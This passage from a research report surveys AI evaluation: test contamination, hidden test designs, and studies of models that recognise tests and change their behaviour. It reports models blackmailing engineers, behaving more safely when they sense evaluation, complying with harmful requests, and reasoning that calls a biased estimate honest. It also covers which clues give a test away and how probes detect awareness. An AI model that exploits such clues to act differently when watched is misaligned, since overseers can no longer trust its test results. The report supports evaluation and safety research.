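The same published test therefore led to a narrow repair and later to a broader one. The broader repair looks like a success of measurement, because researchers found a fault, a developer looked for its cause, and later models improved on more than the original test. A narrow repair can also be appropriate. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. If the trick stops working, users are safer, even though the old test is no longer useful for finding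 faults.

The audit that exposed the narrow repair has weaknesses too. Anthropic usually tries different remedies and looks for ones that improve results on a test it hasn't used in training. If it compares enough remedies, it will pick some that suit that test by luck, like the developer with 20 versions. The audit also covers a limited set of situations, and Anthropic both wrote it and trained the models.

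### What models learn from descriptions of tests

A test can influence later models even if its questions never leak, because people write about it. Papers, news stories and blog posts describe how evaluators set up a dilemma, what they look for and which answers they consider bad, and this text can enter later models' training data.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment shows that this kind of text can change behaviour. The two copies of late-stage o3 differed only in the documents they were trained on about what graders and leaders wanted, and one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. But those documents all concentrated on one subject, while descriptions of any one test are a tiny share of the text on the web, so their effect is probably much weaker.

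Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They think an AI model in an unfamiliar situation does what its training text suggests an AI would do, and that science fiction had suggested bad behavior. If so, published accounts of AI models blackmailing engineers could have the same effect, or could teach a model to recognize the test. They ruled out both possibilities in their experiments by using models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the test.

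Some knowledge of what tests look like seems to come from ordinary text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined Olmo 3, an open-weight family with published versions from each stage of training. They could already separate test questions from real users' messages to some extent using the internal activity of the base models. The separation improved after the next stage, in which the models learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same. The test questions also differed from the users' messages in topic, style and length, so the separation may reflect those differences rather than anything the models had learned about testing.

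Researchers could measure the effect of a particular publication by training one copy of a model on descriptions of a test and another on unrelated text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a method they could adapt. It starts with 11 invented facts and generates 75 types of document about each, such as blog posts and academic papers. The team then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on these documents to instil a chosen behaviour. Using the same method with facts about a real test would show whether reading about the test changes a model's score.

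### Whether the model improved or only its score

Leaked questions can teach a model something useful. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions and then gave it 100 new ones on the same subject.

| | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| After training | 100% | 74% |

The score on the public questions rose by 37.5 points and the score on the new ones by 21. So more than half of the rise carried over to questions the model had never seen, and the other 16.5 points were memorisation. Some of the 21 points may have come from getting used to the format. The public score alone therefore exaggerated the improvement, though part of the gain was real.

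The comparison works because the researchers tested the model before and after training. The model already scored 9.5 points higher on the public questions before training because they were easier, and testing only after training would have made that difference look like memorisation.

Most comparisons of public and hidden questions lack such a baseline, and their results vary. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public ones, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 points. OpenAI's models averaged +8.4 and Anthropic's +4.8. If the public tasks were merely easier, all models should have done somewhat better on them, but that wouldn't obviously explain why some companies' models gained more than others. With so few models, the pattern could also be due to chance. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason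 to investigate further, not as proof of memorisation.

Publishing a test's questions evidently doesn't ruin the test at once. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 hidden ones. The public questions were probably harder, so a leak that added two or three points would have gone unnoticed. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, found almost no difference between public and private results, which had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 models and settings. No model stood out as doing too well on the public part.

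*NitiBench+* has a better design because it provides a baseline for judging later models. It divides its questions into a hidden test, a public set and a reserve, and 13 models ranked in nearly the same order on the hidden and public parts. If a later model does far better on the public part than on the hidden one, its developer has probably trained on the public questions. The paper also cites an older example, GSM1k, a private test that researchers wrote to closely match a popular arithmetic test. Several model families scored up to 13% lower on the private test.

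Even a perfectly matched hidden test only shows whether an improvement carries over to more questions of the same kind. Sonnet 4.5 might well have passed a hidden set of blackmail dilemmas, and Anthropic needed a different kind of test to find its weakness.

### Hidden, rotating and newly written tests

Hiding the questions is the simplest defence, but it makes a test harder for outsiders to check. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, describes this as a direct conflict between two goals. As a compromise, it hides only the questions in current use and publishes the method, the results and 10 to 20 sample grammar questions per language that were never part of the test.

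Outsiders can't check a hidden test for errors themselves, and published samples only let them judge its style. This matters because faulty questions are common, as the reviews of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath showed. But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that its errors will be corrected quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been public since August 2024 when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, while Epoch AI announced the errors in its own hidden test, FrontierMath Tier 4, after about ten months.

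Publishing a hidden test after a delay lets outsiders check old results in full, though too late to affect decisions that people have already made. *Know2Guess* (2026) recommends a public set for development and a hidden test that a trusted body holds, refreshes from recent sources and releases later. The body could also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden questions at the start. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. When the questions come out, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether anyone has altered them.

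Rotating test questions uses them up. If evaluators write 1,000 questions and use 250 a year, releasing each set afterward, the supply lasts four years. But each year's score has a standard error of up to 3.2 percentage points, compared with up to 1.6 if they had used all 1,000 at once. They also have to run some models on both the old and new sets so that scores can be compared across years.

Writing new questions avoids the problem of a limited supply. *CoEval* uses AI models to generate questions after the tested models have finished training, so the tested models cannot have memorised them. But a new question can closely resemble an old one, and a model may generate more questions on subjects where it and related models perform well. People would have to check a sample for errors and difficulty, which takes time.

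Questions about future events offer stronger protection, because nobody knows the answers yet. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared large commercial models with smaller ones that run on a user's own computer. The commercial models were 35.8% ahead on forecasting questions overall but only 8.9% ahead on those whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. Much of their lead came from questions whose outcomes were already in their training data. However, evaluators have to wait for the outcomes, and forecasting questions test only one skill.

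A test kept from the public can still reach the company that makes the model. To test a commercial model, evaluators normally have to send the questions to the provider's servers. The 4.7 million samples that Balloccu and colleagues reported leaked this way. A contract can forbid the provider to keep or train on the questions, but outsiders can't easily check whether the provider complies. With an open-weight model, evaluators can make sure the provider never receives the questions by running the model on their own computers.

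Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop providers from trying many variants of a model and publishing the best. They could do this on Chatbot Arena, even though users wrote their own questions and there was no fixed list to leak. Evaluators can limit the number of attempts, or retest the winner on new questions, where luck on the earlier ones won't help it.

Hiding the questions wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's narrow repair, because Claude could write thousands more dilemmas once the company knew what kind the test contained. To prevent this, evaluators would have to keep the method secret too, and then outsiders couldn't judge what the score means.

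## How well models recognise that they are being tested

Even if evaluators keep a test's questions and method secret, a model may notice from the test itself that nobody really needs its answer. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, but they use the term for several things that don't always occur together:

- A model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use when somebody asks.
- It may think of the possibility by itself while working on a task.
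- It may state its suspicion in its reasoning or answer (verbalised awareness).
- It may behave differently as a result.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) mention an early example in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. During an information-retrieval test, Claude 3 Opus said that somebody might have inserted a piece of text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

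A remark like that shows that the model recognised the test, but a model can also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked them after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so counting only those would have suggested that awareness had declined.

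### Asking models to spot the tests

The most direct way to measure this ability is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first systematic benchmark of this kind, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

They scored models by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript looks more test-like to the model than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose a model answers five questions about each of six transcripts, and each transcript's score is the share of answers that call it a test:

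| Transcripts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Three tests | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Three from real use | 0.6, 0.2, 0.0 |

Pairing each test with each real transcript gives nine pairs. The test that scored 0.8 scored higher than all three real transcripts. The one that scored 0.6 scored higher than two and tied with the third, and the tie counts as half. The one that scored 0.4 scored higher than two. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 2.5 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.83.

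The best overall result among the nine frontier models in the benchmark was, by coincidence, also 0.83. On transcripts of agents, which use tools over many steps, the best result was 0.95. Later papers disagree about how well people did. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a human score of about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819, possibly because it used only the chat transcripts.

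Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They tested 12 models, whose AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89:

| Models, oldest first | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
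| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

In each closed family, the newest model scored highest. The Claude comparison is the least informative because Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so the difference may come from size as much as age. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, so current models may well score higher.

### How questions and transcripts affect the score

Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination of up to five for each model. Choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by as much as 0.08, but did not raise it for three of the six models they compared.

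The wording of the question affects a model's answer partly because different wordings can be about different things. GPT-5.4 almost never called tasks from SWE-bench tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but nearly always recognised a benchmark when asked where the same tasks came from. Both answers are reasonable, because SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real software faults.

A model's judgement of whether a transcript comes from a test may also depend on the style of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions written by all six. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when ideally it would explain none. Most of this effect came from the writer's style. When the judges instead saw only the user's first message and their own reply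 to it, they rated the requests sent to Opus 4.5 the most test-like.

The best remedy is to use real transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where there aren't enough of these, Li and colleagues adjust the scores of the real transcripts so that every group, such as chats with OpenAI models, has the same average and spread, and combine 10% of the adjusted score with 90% of the original. This raised the AUROC of the six models by 0.03 to 0.07, close to the result with same-family transcripts. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't include this correction, so it may be slightly too low. But some of the gain could come from breaking ties, because the correction changes the scores of real transcripts and not those of tests.

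### When the question creates the suspicion

Asking a model whether it is reading a test may itself make the model suspect one. In the experiment with coding sessions, the models answered "test" about half the time, although none of the sessions was a test. A high rate of "test" answers on a benchmark is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that models recognise the benchmark as a test.

AUROC solves part of the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the question adds 0.2 to all six scores in the example, the AUROC is still 0.83. But if it adds 0.2 only to the two real transcripts that already looked slightly suspicious, raising their scores to 0.8 and 0.4, the AUROC drops to 0.67, although the model's underlying ability is the same.

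Hints affect models unevenly. When Nayan and colleagues added an explicit statement about being tested to the instructions of 35 open-weight models, the AUROC fell for 21 and rose for 14.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That is plausible if the model answers honestly, but they didn't test whether it does. A high score is weaker evidence that a model recognises a test during the task, because the judge reads a finished transcript, while a model partway through has seen only the beginning.

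### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can look inside a model instead of asking it whether it is being tested. As a model processes text, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers use a linear probe to find a pattern in these numbers that separates two kinds of text.

Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they calculated

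v = [(r₁ − t₁) + (r₂ − t₂) + … + (r₁₆ − t₁₆)] / 16

score of a new prompt = a · v / |v|

where r and t are the activations at the end of the real-user and evaluator prompts, a is the activation at the end of the new prompt, and |v| is the length of v. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A high score means that the prompt looks like real use.

This example uses two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. If v / |v| is (0.6, −0.8), a prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A prompt with activations (1, 2) scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, and this lower score means it looks more like a test.

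Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on messages from real users and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six open-weight models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. Picking the best of dozens of layers inflates this score slightly, but randomly chosen directions stayed near 0.5, so the activations contained some information about where a prompt came from.

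### What models state about being tested

Researchers usually measure verbalised awareness by having another model search the output for statements about tests. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because it thinks it is being tested). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and nearly all the rest scored 1 (a weak or ambiguous hint).

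These rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The researchers also tried a looser scale from 0 to 100 that defined only its two ends. For the Olmo 3 models trained as assistants, the looser judge found some awareness in 57% to 67% of answers, compared with 3% to 6% for the strict judge. The researchers read 80 answers that the strict judge had scored 0 and the looser one had scored at least 75. Only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. Many of the others discussed how to follow instructions or stay in an assigned role.

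The choice of test also matters. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports stated awareness in 12.6% to 51.8% of outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its benchmarks consisted of harmful requests, which may look more like a test than the role-playing questions in MASK.

Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like also produced the most statements about tests. The two were at most weakly related, with a rank correlation (which can range from −1 to 1) that never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value.

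That figure is weaker evidence against the probe than it looks, because so few answers contained any statement. If 5% of answers do, even a probe that ranked all of them ahead of the other 95% would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. The comparison with random directions is better evidence, because the probe's highest correlation was no better than theirs in four of the six models.

*Model Organism* tests directly whether a probe can detect a suspicion of being tested that a model doesn't state. It uses a model trained to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to keep that belief out of its reasoning. Each answer could then be labelled by whether it contained the symbol. A probe based on the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.485 across four benchmarks. The best of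 the ten probes tested reached 0.661.

However, the symbol mostly marked exam-style questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU but only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model in its instructions that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. The model had therefore learned to link the symbol to evaluation in general, but it rarely treated a harmful request as a test unless told it was one. A probe for a broader kind of awareness could therefore fail to predict the symbol.

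### Changes during training

In the Olmo 3 models, the internal separation between tests and real use stopped improving once the models had learned from example answers. Stated awareness followed a different course in the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Stage of training | Answers with any stated awareness |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9% |
| After learning from example answers | 3.4% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 3.8% |
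| Final reasoning model, after reinforcement learning | 6.1% |

The smaller Olmo model showed no clear rise after the second stage. But Feng and colleagues also found that stated awareness in the 32-billion-parameter family was similar after the two middle stages and much higher after reinforcement learning. They tested these three versions on harmful requests. All three wrote out their reasoning, so the increase wasn't simply due to the last one starting to reason. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make this model mention tests more often without making its activations separate tests from non-tests any better.

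According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a much larger rise in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of being tested went from 20% to 80% during training.

### Steering a model towards suspicion

A probe may distinguish tests from deployment using information that the model itself never uses. Researchers can check this with activation steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activations while it generates text.

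When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "test" side, the average score for stated awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering the other way made little difference because the scores were already close to zero. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and strong steering sometimes made the model return nothing.

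Heidari and colleagues conclude that steering had a greater effect after each stage of training. Their results support this for the smaller Olmo model, but in the larger one steering had the greatest effect on the base model.

Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding a direction derived from prompts that mention evaluators. The model then labelled every real-use prompt in one dataset as a test. Random directions had no such effect, so it is unlikely that any large disturbance would produce the same result. But steering can't show that the model normally uses this direction to recognise tests, because adding it might simply make the model more likely to write about evaluators.

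Feng and colleagues instead suppressed the signal. They found 5,000 neurons (single numbers among the activations) whose values differed most between sentences about being tested and other reasoning. When they fixed these neurons at their average values for other reasoning, stated awareness fell to at most 1.4% in all their main experiments. Fixing random neurons had little effect. The intervention also lowered a probe's "test" score on unchanged text, which suggests that the internal signal and the statements share some causes, despite the weak correlation Heidari and colleagues found.

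### Recognising tests or recognising benchmark style

Benchmark questions tend to look alike, with numbered options and fixed layouts, while real requests are usually informal. A probe could separate the two without detecting anything about testing. Devbunova examined this in Llama 3.1 8B by creating all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests:

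| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test questions in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests in conversational form | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, had learned to detect the format. The other probe did much better, but its training and test prompts came from the same four collections. It may partly have learned to recognise those collections, so it would need testing on new ones.

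Models asked directly whether they are being tested can also rely on format. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714 on chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' benchmark. On Devbunova's prompts, where format no longer revealed the answer, the best result was 0.622. The score of one version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the frontier models in *EvalDetectBench* may rely less on format.

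The probe used by Heidari and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because its paired prompts differ only in the words that indicate a user or an evaluator. But the choice of those words also has a large effect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing real use, and applied the resulting 36 probes to four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Among three probes with the same announcement of a test, changing only the description of real use moved the correlation between model size and probe score from +0.94 to −0.82. A researcher could have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested, or less aware, depending on that description.

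Across all 36 probes, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. That exact figure is uncertain because it comes from only four small models, but the correlation was also sometimes positive and sometimes negative in two other model families. Noël recommends averaging over many wordings, since adding more test questions hardly helps. Without this averaging, probe scores are a poor way to rank models by awareness.

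### What gives a test away

Some clues are easy to remove. One task in *EvalDetectBench* requested a business spreadsheet and included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 considered the request practical, because people review work in real offices too.

Automated audits, in which an AI model plays the user, were the hardest tests to recognise. GPT-5.4 called them tests about 62% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so 91% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97%. These figures are averages over the questions chosen for each model.

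Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish clues in the environment, such as unrealistic files or tools, from clues in the task itself. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude for real coding work so that they could compare real tasks with test tasks and measure each kind of clue separately. Evaluators can make an environment more realistic, for example by copying real files, but the task is harder to disguise because many safety tests involve high-stakes decisions that companies probably don't yet give to AI. A model that knows how people normally use it could reasonably suspect a test even if the files are convincing.

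## How recognising a test changes a model's behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still answer as it would answer a real user. The test result is misleading only if recognising the test changes the model's behaviour. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often this happens and whether the model then behaves better or worse.

### How large the error can be

Let p be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests. Let a be the rate of bad behaviour in those runs and b the rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

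m = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 5% of the others. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in real use is 5%, nearly three times the measured rate.

Models do make that mistake, however. If q is the share of real conversations that a model takes for tests, the error is

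m − real rate = (p − q) × (a − b)

If models suspect a test in 20% of real use (q = 20%), the real rate is 4.2% and the test result is 2.4 percentage points too low. The formula assumes that the test covers the same situations as real use. The error disappears if suspecting a test doesn't change behaviour (a = b), or if the test raises suspicion as often as real use does (p = q), so evaluators don't need a test that no model suspects.

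Recognition can also distort comparisons between versions of a model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it doesn't. If the next version recognises 90% of tests instead of 50%, and those two rates stay the same, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 3% to 1.4%. The new version looks more than twice as safe only because it recognises more tests.

Evaluators who know p, the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, can work out how far the measured rate of bad behaviour, m, might understate the rate in unrecognised runs, b. If recognition can only improve behaviour, the worst case is that the model behaves perfectly in every recognised run, which makes b equal to m / (1 − p). At a recognition rate of 80%, b could be up to five times m, and at 95% up to 20 times. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards.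 If it recognised the same share while working, b would be at most about 1.8 times m.

### Why comparing the runs doesn't prove cause

Evaluators can sort runs by whether the model mentioned a test and compare the two groups. The trouble is that the groups may differ in other ways. Here is an invented example in which recognition has no effect at all:

| | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
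| Blatantly harmful requests | 9 bad answers in 900 | 1 in 100 |
| Subtly harmful requests | 9 in 100 | 81 in 900 |
| All requests | 18 in 1,000 (1.8%) | 82 in 1,000 (8.2%) |

The model gives bad answers to 1% of the blatant requests and 9% of the subtle ones, whether or not it recognises them as tests. Its overall rate of bad answers is lower for the requests it recognises because blatant requests are both easier to recognise and easier to refuse.

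In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave harmful requests to three open-weight models. One of them, QwQ-32B, carried out the request in 16.4% of the cases where its reasoning mentioned a test and 38.8% of those where it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think this is because the requests that didn't prompt a mention of testing were less harmful. Alternatively, a model that is already going to refuse may add, as one more reason, that the user could be testing it.

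To isolate the effect, evaluators can write two versions of each scenario, one with an extra clue that it is a test, and choose between them at random for each run. Suppose the clue raises recognition from 50% to 90% and lowers bad behaviour from 3% to 1.4%. The effect of recognition is then

(1.4 − 3) / (0.9 − 0.5) = −4 percentage points

which is the true difference between a and b in the earlier example. The calculation works only if the clue affects behaviour through recognition and in no other way.

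### Telling a model about the test

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 models harmful requests within a role-play meant to get around their refusals. They varied the information in the instructions. In one condition, they told the model that it was in a formal evaluation, what the evaluation measured and what might follow from the result. In another, they gave it records of its five most recent evaluations. In a third, they kept those records but added a false hint that no evaluation was taking place.

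The table gives the share of safe answers for four of the models, with the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation in brackets:

| Model | No information | Full notice | Records of past tests | Records and false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) | 74% (11%) |
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) | 72% (6%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% (1%) | 21% (9%) | 44% (14%) | 20% (9%) |
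| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) | 2% (7%) |

Fan and colleagues controlled the instructions, so they can be confident that the added information changed the answers, but it is less clear that recognising the test was the reason. When given records of past tests, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned an evaluation in 92% of its answers, and only 7% of its answers were safe. For Mistral Large, the false hint removed nearly all mentions of an evaluation, but the share of safe answers fell only from 92% to 72%.

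Qwen2.5-32B provides the clearest evidence that something other than stated recognition made answers safer. The effect of the records is best measured against a condition with the same instructions but no records, where 5% of the model's answers were safe and 5% mentioned an evaluation. Adding the records raised the share of safe answers by 39 percentage points and the share that mentioned an evaluation by 9. Each extra answer that mentions an evaluation can account for at most one extra safe answer, so stated recognition can explain at most 9 of the 39 points. Either the model recognised many more tests than it mentioned, or the records influenced it directly, perhaps by giving it earlier refusals to imitate.

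The full notice has a similar problem, because it told the models both that they were being evaluated and what the evaluators were measuring. A person who knows that an exam is about safety will answer differently from one who knows only that it is an exam. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which knowing how evaluations are designed was enough to raise models' safety scores.

Fan and colleagues found that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters changed their behaviour little when they recognised a test. Larger models changed much more, though the amount varied widely among them. Results from small models may therefore understate the effect in frontier models.

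### Changing the signal inside the model

Researchers can also keep the request the same and change the model's internal signal that it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe to find this signal, using passages of reasoning that did or didn't mention a test, then edited the model's parameters to strengthen or weaken the signal.

They tried the edited models on 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript from Stanford University. A model counted as complying if it sent content to a document-writing tool. The table shows how often each model complied:

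| Model | Steered away from awareness | Unedited | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |

For the first two models, stronger awareness of being tested led to worse behaviour. One likely reason is that the edit also made the models more inclined to treat a request as a harmless exercise. On another set of prompts, the edit raised the share of QwQ's answers that treated the request this way from 32% to 71%. The unedited models also complied more often when a request used an invented name instead of a real one. QwQ forged transcripts from "Test University" 69.7% of the time, about twice its rate for Stanford. A model that behaves this way looks more dangerous in an artificial test than it is in real use.

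Qwen3 behaved differently. Steering it away from awareness doubled its compliance, so suspicion of a test may have made it comply less. But steering it towards awareness didn't make it safer, and an edit that just damaged its ability to refuse would also have raised compliance. Comparing the results with those of random edits of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change in compliance on two other sets of requests, where an AI judge decided whether the model had complied. They suspect the judge missed partial refusals.

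Anthropic ran a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn says Anthropic found internal features that had become stronger during alignment training. Several were associated with fake or suspicious content, fiction, or machine-written text. When Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

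That is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it had recognised the tests. Another possible explanation is that a model may need the same feature to notice that a request comes from a fraudster, so suppressing it could make the model easier to fool even in real use.

### Editing the written reasoning

If saying that it is being tested makes a model behave better, deleting that statement from its reasoning should make it behave worse. Researchers have tried this on open-weight models, whose reasoning they can stop, edit and restart, and have reached different conclusions.

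In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026), from the company Goodfire and AISI, studied models including Kimi K2.5. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that they found newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this raises the models' safety scores. Feng and colleagues cite Aranguri and Bloom's work as evidence that changing the reasoning can reduce refusals.

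Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, describes a contrary result from Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026). They added or removed sentences about being tested partway through the reasoning of open-weight models and saw only a limited effect on behaviour.

Feng and colleagues offer a possible explanation for both results. When they suppressed neurons in QwQ-32B linked to statements about testing, the model refused fewer harmful requests. Even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, the refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Suppressing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. The drop on these questions can't have come from removing statements about testing, because the model had made none.

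To find out what did explain it, they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusal. About half of the lost refusals came back. They divided the original fall in refusals into three parts:

- 4% to 10% came from runs in which the model had originally mentioned a test
- 48% to 57% came from a direct effect on refusal
- the remaining 39% to 47% came from weaker unstated awareness or from other internal changes

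The first part may be zero, given its margin of error, and the last is an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness. Although the estimates come from a single model, they are a good reason to doubt that awareness causes the whole change in a steering experiment. The same neurons can help a model both suspect a test and refuse a request.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from calling different interventions by the same name. Removing a sentence about testing from the model's reasoning leaves in place every clue in the prompt and probably much of the internal signal. Knecht and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with recognition having a large effect, as long as that effect doesn't depend on the model writing down its suspicion. Steering acts on the unstated signal but can also disturb other things, while the model may infer from a notice in the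 prompt which answer the evaluators want.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of what influenced its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate in steps to 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest and unaffected by the bet.

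Betley and colleagues could detect the bias without relying on what the model wrote about its motives, because they compared prompts that differed only in which side of the threshold helped the good cause. Evaluators can study test awareness in the same way, by changing one clue that the prompt is a test and comparing the answers.

The disagreement may also come partly from what a model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. This comparison between runs doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the difference, but it shows how an average over all mentions of "testing" could hide two opposite effects.

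That could help to explain why two studies of QwQ-32B got opposite results when they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues found that it refused less, whereas Abdelnabi and Salem found that it complied less. Abdelnabi and Salem's awareness signal seems to have combined suspicion of a safety test with the idea that nothing in the request was real. The tasks also differed. Theirs included forging a document for an invented university, which is easy to treat as an exercise, while many of the requests in Feng and colleagues' tests were plainly dangerous.

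Together, the experiments make it likely that recognising a test changes the behaviour of at least some models. Evaluators can't use them to correct a new model's score, because the size and even the direction of the effect vary with the model, the task and the kind of test the model infers it is taking.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

The uncertainty affected the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic gave Apollo Research early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January, and released the model less than two weeks later. Apollo found no severe misalignment in its first tests, but the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

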